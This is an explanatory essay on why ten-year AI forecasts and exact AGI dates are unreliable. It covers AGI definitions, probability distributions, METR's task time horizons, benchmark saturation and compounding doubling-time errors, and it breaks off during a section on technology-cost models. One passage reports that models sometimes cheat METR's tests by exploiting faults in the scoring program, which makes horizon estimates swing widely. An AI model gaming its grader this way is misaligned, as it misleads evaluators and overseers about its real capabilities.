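# Forecasting AI ten years ahead: why extended trend lines and exact AGI dates are unreliable

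## What does a ten-year forecast of AI claim?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Some forecasters survey AI researchers. Others pool the guesses of large crowds on forecasting websites and prediction markets, build models from the growth of computing power, or extend a curve fitted to past results. Most want to know when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) will arrive, meaning, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Over the past five years, the dates they predict have moved much closer to the present. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, rated that shift a robust signal but any particular date a weak one, because the dates have no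 track record and vary widely with the assumptions behind them.

Most claims about AI in the mid-2030s either extend a recent trend or name the year in which AGI will arrive. Both kinds usually leave out exactly what is supposed to happen and how sure the forecaster is.

### Capability, use and effect

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. *Capability* begins when a system that can do a task first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people have worked that capability into widely used products and routines. *Societal transformation* starts when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, while economists tend to forecast economic effects. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who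 expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, even though they seem to disagree.

Two economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked at all three in a study of March 2026. According to UNIAN's *Придется жить на пособия*, Maximilian Massenkoff and Peter McCrory estimated that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, while people actually used them for 33%. In the occupations most exposed to AI they found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022, though hiring of young workers had slowed. ("Help with" is a loose standard, and nobody should read 94% as the share of the work that AI could take over.)

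Predicting how long the gaps between these events will last is a separate problem. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. A forecaster who gives a date for AGI and then describes the economy of that year is also forecasting how quickly AI will spread, which needs its own argument.

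### What counts as AGI

Forecasters who stick to capability still disagree about what they are forecasting. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of occupations, and much of that work is physical. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in an overview that a 1997 definition covered "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions later dropped physical tasks, once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects.

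*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with five levels, "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". The paper argues that the field needs shared, testable definitions, partly so that people know what a prediction refers to. ChatGPT already qualified as "emerging" AGI when the paper was written, so if that level counts, AGI has existed for years. But as Scientific American pointed out, the paper does not settle which tasks to test, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to set the human standard.

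A much tighter test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and of *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets these conditions:

- The system is on sale, and running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.
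- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- The human standard is performance in 2025, so the bar does not rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

A system that outperformed people at most paid work but did worse than good tax lawyers at tax law would pass OpenAI's test and fail this one. AI could pass the two tests years apart, and headline writers would use "AGI" for both dates.

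### Two kinds of straight line

Extending a trend avoids disputes over definitions, because the forecaster predicts a number that someone already measures. But the forecaster has to make a different choice, which is easy to miss in the phrase "if the trend continues in a straight line".

Suppose a quantity is 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. One forecaster notices that it rose by 2 in the last year and adds 2 every year, which gives 4 + 2*t* after *t* more years, or 24 after ten. Another forecaster notices that it doubled each year and keeps doubling it, which gives 4 × 2^*t*, or 4,096 after ten years, about 170 times as much.

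Both have drawn a straight line, but on different scales. On an ordinary scale, equal vertical distances stand for equal amounts, so adding 2 a year looks straight and doubling curves steeply upward. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the gap from 1 to 2 is as tall as the gap from 2 to 4 or from 2,000 to 4,000. The doubling series now looks straight, and the series that adds 2 a year flattens. Growth by any constant yearly percentage gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and forecasters often describe it by its *doubling time*, which here is one year.

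Well-known AI trends tend to involve quantities that double at regular intervals. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Someone who expects this trend to continue is predicting exponential growth in task length, even though the trend looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

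The three invented points also fit a rule that isn't a straight line on either scale. If the yearly increase grows by one each time, the series runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and reaches 79 ten years after the third point. Doubling fits the three points just as exactly but gives 4,096, so the forecaster needs something other than the data to choose between the two.

### What "AGI in 2036" leaves out

A *point forecast* names one value, such as AGI in 2036. A forecaster who has thought about the matter bases it on a *probability distribution over dates*, which divides 100% of their belief among the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. Here is an invented example.

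| When AGI arrives | Chance | Total chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 40% | 50% |
| 2037 to 2045 | 20% | 70% |
| After 2045, or never | 30% | |

The year by which the total reaches a given percentage is a *percentile*. In this distribution, 2029 is the 10th percentile, 2036 is the 50th, or *median*, and 2045 is the 70th. Forecasters like to quote medians because an average date does not exist if "never" has any probability, while a median exists as long as "never" has less than half.

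A forecaster whose median is 2036 can still think AGI is unlikely to arrive in that year. If the 40% for 2030 to 2036 is spread evenly over those seven years, the chance that AGI arrives in 2036 itself is just under 6%. Shortening the forecast to "AGI in 2036" also drops the 10% chance of AGI by 2029, which a safety regulator might care about most, and the 30% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2045, which matters to someone choosing a career. A second, far more confident forecaster who gave 2% by 2033 and 98% by 2039 could have the same median, so the short version would not distinguish the two forecasts.

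Real distributions can be wider than the invented one. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports that AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines could take over every human occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

Medians also move when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 2029 ends without AGI and no other relevant evidence has appeared. The forecaster removes the 10% probability given to AGI by then and rescales the rest. The median moves to early 2039, more than two years later than before, simply because the early dates have passed.

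Readers tend to mistake such changes for broken promises. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous programming, though other members of the team had later dates in mind, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cites the Guardian. The median usually falls later than the most likely year when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo has written that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, and that they later lengthened slightly because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

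In November 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as an admission that AGI was not coming in 2027. The team's next model gave May 2031 for an AI that codes almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reminded readers that these were representative values from a probability model, not promises of arrival in a given month. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that by November 2026 Eli Lifland, a member of the team, had moved his median for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The earlier delay was a change in the odds, and it was a mistake to treat it as ruling out 2027.

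### Why ten years is harder than one

Checking whether a forecast came true requires a *resolution criterion*, a written test of whether the event has happened. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and he marks them a year later, which few people do. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that, of the ten predictions marked most recently, two came true, five came partly true and three failed, under the rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The last item on Benaich's new list, from October 2026, is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Unless he supplies one in the meantime, he will be choosing the test after he has seen what happened.

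The Forecasting Research Institute solved this problem with a vote. Its question is whether more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI as defined exists. The vote makes the question answerable, but it also means that forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion.

Even when a forecast has a clear test, its probabilities still need checking. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will occur. Checking calibration takes a long run of resolved questions, because one event can't show whether a probability was right. If AGI arrives in 2028, the invented forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by 2029 may have been badly wrong, or 10% may have been right and the unlikely outcome happened.

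Such a run is easy to collect for one-year forecasts but hardly exists for ten-year ones. Someone who makes a first ten-year forecast at thirty, and waits for each result before making the next, will have only four results by seventy. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed the forecasts he had published in March 2025 and found that, 18 months on, he had underestimated the pace of progress, as had most other forecasters. He can now adjust. Someone who made the same error about 2035 will learn of it too late to adjust, and the error will compound in the meantime because each year's growth builds on a total that is already wrong.

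A good record on short-range forecasts is not enough to show skill at long-range ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how their performance declines on other kinds. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about people. Skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting a vague, unprecedented event, for which forecasters have no past results to learn from.

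Long-range forecasters revise their forecasts in response to news because they don't yet have results. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked prominent forecasters using roughly the same definition for each. Several moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. These revisions may all have been sensible responses to evidence, but no AGI forecast came due in between to show which ones were improvements.

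Ten years also gives people time to react. The chip industry made Moore's law, an observation about how fast chips were improving, into a planning target, which helped keep it true. A warning about AI could have the opposite effect by leading governments to slow development. Careful forecasters therefore make *conditional forecasts*, which apply only if a stated condition is met. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues expect an AI that can take over AI research in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much. If governments impose a pause, that forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

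### Three dates from 2026

thezvi reports that those same forecasters see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who answered in April and May 2026, gave a median AGI date of 2050. That date is conditional too, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%.

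The latest date comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its newest survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 2098 for *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It reports a median of 2042 for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which the survey describes as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

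## How well do we measure the trends that forecasters extend?

Forecasters who extend AI trends rely on results from tests that people design, run and score. The trend they extend most often is probably METR's time horizon. *AI 2027* called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. To judge between these views, we need to know how METR gets its numbers.

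### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second. One of the hardest is to write software that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 critique by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, reports that the specification for this task is 3,000 words long and that human experts needed 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

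METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, describes the procedure, which has four steps.

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (For times of one hour and four hours that is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one slow worker matters less.)
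2. METR connects the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. The model makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores them.
3. METR fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

The curve is logistic, the same S-shape that forecasters use for growth that levels off, but here it runs downhill from easy tasks to hard ones. If *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is

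*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

At *t* = *h* the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The success rate is 80% at *t* = *h* / 4^(1/*k*), so when *k* is small, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates of the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. METR's curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies that the model would complete one in five tasks that take a person 52 hours. METR had very little data to check this, because only 14 of its 170 tasks at the time took people eight hours or more.

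A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR re-estimated its horizons using an enlarged set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The first five rows below are from that release. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the Mythos figure is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

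| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
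| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the calculation that stops a fitted curve from following chance results too closely. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for instance, at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert. The January figures for recent models are probably a little high because they predate the correction.

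METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The estimate depends on where the line starts. From the same January data, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A forecaster who quotes only one of these figures is judging which period is the best guide to the future.

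### Same models, different numbers

METR's January release also shows how the choice of tasks affects the trend, because METR retested some of the same models on an updated set. The update cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the earlier point and raising the later one made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change to having updated its tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them, and it thinks the new collection is better overall.

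The human times are also less certain than they look. Of the 31 tasks in the new collection that last eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

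If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line sits too high on a logarithmic chart, but its slope is unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so METR would be understating the growth.

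Test software can also change a score. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold suited them. METR measured o3's horizon at 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect.

The differences were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The first score is the one to compare with other companies' models, while the second is closer to what a customer with the right tools might get. A trend line that uses one kind of score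 for last year and the other for this year will show progress that didn't happen.

### Running out of hard tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks METR had, so its interval runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At a doubling time of four months, the ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart.

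When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The last row of the table is therefore a lower bound and can't show whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

Cheating makes measurements at this end of the scale even less reliable. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and METR's reviewers have to decide how to count such attempts. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and said the figures were not robust. If a model already succeeds at most long tasks, reclassifying a few attempts is enough to move the 50% point a very long way.

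In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the ceiling is less of a problem at a stricter standard, such as 80% success, where horizons are much shorter and METR's tasks still leave plenty of room. The Forecasting Research Institute records that the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes after METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May. Marcus would like to see 95% or 99%, since unreliability keeps many businesses from using these systems. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that the result would be very sensitive to mistakes in the test. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

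METR has since built harder tests, which include more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the new results. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

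### Why percentage scores bend

Most AI tests report the percentage of problems that a model gets right, so scores cannot rise above 100%. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between and the set shrank from 50 problems to 43.

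A straight line through those two scores rises by 6.6 percentage points a month and would pass 100% within the next month, so it is no use for forecasting. The score's trend also bends near 0% and 100%, even if the model's ability grows at a steady rate.

Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, start at 1 to 27 and triple with each year of progress.

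| Year | Odds of success | Score | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 27 | 4% | |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6 points |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 points |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 points |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 points |
| 6 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 6 points |

Someone who looks only at the scores will think AI progress sped up sharply in year 2 and stalled in year 5, even though the example assumes steady improvement throughout. Real tests contain problems of varying difficulty, which stretches out the middle of the curve, but the ends still flatten because scores can't go below 0 or above 100.

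Converting scores back into odds removes the bend in this invented example, but in practice it doesn't help much near the maximum score. On a test of 43 problems, a model that gets 41 right has odds of 20.5 to 1, and one that gets 42 right has odds of 42 to 1. One more correct answer roughly doubles the odds, and that problem might have a faulty answer key.

A test is useful only while models' scores are in the middle of its range. Sarma and colleagues say that models often score near the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. They add that models have sometimes seen the questions in training, which inflates their scores. A forecaster who wants a series long enough to extend for ten years has to combine several tests, which requires a common unit of difficulty, such as METR's measure of how long tasks take humans.

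Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size like degrees Celsius, so we can say which of two models is better but not how much better. On METR's chart of task length, the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, but the two steps may not be equally large improvements in the model. If Lewis is right, "AI is improving exponentially" describes task length, and ability in some deeper sense could grow at a different rate. Forecasters can still forecast task length, but they can't assume that AI progress in general follows the same curve.

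Marcus and Davis object to measuring tasks by human time, which they call a flawed premise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) has a reasonable reply. The time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, perhaps because models have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. Human time is therefore a good measure for the tasks METR chose, but this result doesn't show how well it works for others.

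### Clean tasks and messy work

*Construct validity* is the question of whether a test measures the thing that people use it to talk about. People use METR's chart to talk about AI doing jobs. METR itself tells them to be careful, and lists several differences between its tasks and paid work:

- Its programs can score every task automatically, which rules out a lot of work that calls for judgement.
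- The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks involve making careful use of a limited resource, or punish a single mistake.
- The people METR timed came to each task cold, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less.

When METR judged the models' work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program, performance dropped substantially. METR had already warned in its 2025 post that the models of the day couldn't reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant, which takes little specialist skill.

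Witkin accepts that METR has been open about the artificial tasks. He objects more strongly to the human participants, whom he calls an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR says most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Bias in the sample would affect the level of every horizon, and it would also affect the trend if it differed between short and long tasks.

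METR's November tests partly measured judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

AI companies have started to release better evidence on messy work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete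 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data to dispute METR's chart. Naam estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes with an 80% success rate inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and tasks of about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extended trend, so the gap is widening.

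He is surely right about the level. Anyone who uses METR's chart to tell a manager that AI can now do sixteen-hour jobs is misleading them. His point about growth is weaker as a general claim, because it depends on which success rate is used. A logistic curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which means the time doubled roughly every five months, close to METR's pace. A curve drawn through two points is very rough, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. But the figures are compatible with AI improving quickly at getting hard work right half the time and slowly at getting easier work right nearly always.

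### When imperfect measures agree

Each of these measures has faults, but forecasters can still learn something when measures with different faults agree. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect signals rather than searching for a definitive one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The data were weaker, but METR found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

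Newer models also do better on a measure that uses money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was a modest $3,300, but the direction of change matches that of the time horizons.

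Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which can average out the quirks of any single test but can't correct for a bias toward easily scored problems if most of the benchmarks have it. METR has the same concern about Anthropic's internal index. It found that the index was rising nearly twice as fast as before, but cautioned that it covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't do much to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

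Measures of AI progress sometimes disagree. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed tracking *log-perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period METR's time horizon grew about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to roughly six hours. Zvi's explanation is that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. A forecaster who extended the log-perplexity trend in 2025 would have predicted almost no progress, and would have missed the large improvement in log-perplexity itself that began with GPT-5.3.

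## What do ten years of compounding do to a small error?

Someone with a perfectly reliable measure of AI progress would still have to decide how fast it is growing, and over ten years a small mistake about the growth rate becomes a very large one. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, then after *T* days it has grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

The exponent, *T*/*d*, is the number of doublings. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so a quantity that doubles every 131 days will double about 28 times. If the true doubling time is 118 days, which is 10% shorter, the quantity will double about 31 times. Three extra doublings make the result about eight times as large. Over a single year, the same error changes the result by only 24%.

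### One series, three answers

Here is what each of the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 implies if it holds for a decade.

| Start of the trend line | Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 18.6 | about 400,000 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 27.9 | about 250 million times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 41.0 | about 2.3 trillion times |

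The forecast in the bottom row is more than five million times the one in the top row, only because the trend line starts in a different year. Rounding also matters, since METR's exact doubling time for the line from 2024 is 88.6 days, and using that instead of 89 raises the growth from 2.3 trillion-fold to 2.6 trillion-fold.

These multiples can be converted back into task lengths, starting from the 16 hours that METR gave as a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview and counting 2,000 hours as a working year. With a doubling time of 196.5 days, models ten years later could do tasks that take one person about 3,000 working years. With 131 days, the figure is two million working years. With 89 days, it is 18 billion, or more than two years of full-time work for everyone now alive. Nobody could time a person on any of these tasks, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have such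 a horizon.

Even if forecasters agree on a starting year, uncertainty about the doubling time leads to very different ten-year forecasts. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over ten years, a 107-day doubling time gives growth of about 19 billion times, while a 161-day doubling time gives about 7 million times. METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it accounts for luck in which tasks METR used but not for the possibility that the growth rate will change.

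Small revisions to the doubling time also have large effects on a ten-year forecast. Dror Poleg's chart, based on METR's results file with data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series. That is only 4% shorter than METR's January figure, but it nearly doubles the ten-year forecast. The latest revision came with the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with roughly four on the older chart. Over ten years, that difference of about 12 days per doubling changes the forecast by a factor of ten.

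An error in the starting level does much less harm than an error in the growth rate, because it doesn't compound. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. If the growth rate is right, a forecast that starts from the wrong end of that interval will still be off by a factor of 13 in 2036.

### Asking when instead of how much

The same formula gives much more useful answers when the forecaster fixes a level and asks for the date. The waiting time is

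*T* = *d* × log₂(threshold / current level)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to go. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes growth of 125 times, which is about seven doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that takes 1.7 years. It takes 2.5 years at 131 days and 3.8 years at 196.5 days. Forecasters who disagreed by a factor of five million about the level in ten years now disagree by about two years.

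Forecasting when a trend will reach a threshold uses the same data and assumptions as forecasting its level in a given year. The doubling time is in the exponent in a level forecast, but in a date forecast it only multiplies the number of doublings. If the estimated doubling time is 10% too long, the forecast wait is also 10% too long. The spread of dates still widens for more distant thresholds. For a threshold 20 doublings away, the three growth rates give waits of between 4.9 and 10.8 years.

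Nobody knows what time horizon a model would need before it could do a given job. Raising that threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which take 10 months at the fastest of METR's rates and 21 months at the slowest. Two people whose guesses differ by a factor of ten will therefore forecast dates less than two years apart if they accept the same growth rate.

The same reasoning applies to the gap between METR's clean tasks and messy work. The factor of 33 that Naam found at OpenAI is five doublings. If both measures grow at the same rate, AI will reach any given task length in real work between 1.2 and 2.7 years after it does so on benchmarks. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His claim that the real-world measure grows more slowly matters more for dates. If it doubled only once a year, those seven doublings would take seven years, and the delay would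 grow with each new threshold.

Using the latest starting level shortens the wait a little. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, which is 1.4 to 3 years at METR's three rates.

If a forecaster only wants to know whether models will pass 2,000 hours within ten years, the estimated growth rate can be wrong by a wide margin without changing the answer. Starting from 16 hours, one doubling every 17 months would be enough, and even METR's slowest trend is more than two and a half times as fast. But the answer does depend on growth continuing. If the horizon levels off after six doublings, at about 1,000 hours, models never reach 2,000 hours and all three dates are wrong.

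An exponential trend extended to 2036 is close to worthless as a forecast of the level AI will reach that year. A forecast date can be informative, as long as the forecaster names the threshold AI is supposed to cross and has a reason to expect growth to last until then.

### Replaying the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far off such forecasts usually are for the cost of ordinary technologies. They collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

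Their model is a *random walk with drift*. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

A drift of −0.10, for instance, means costs fall by about 10% in a typical year. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected, the model forecasts from the higher price, whereas extending a line fitted through all the data implies that the price will return to the line.

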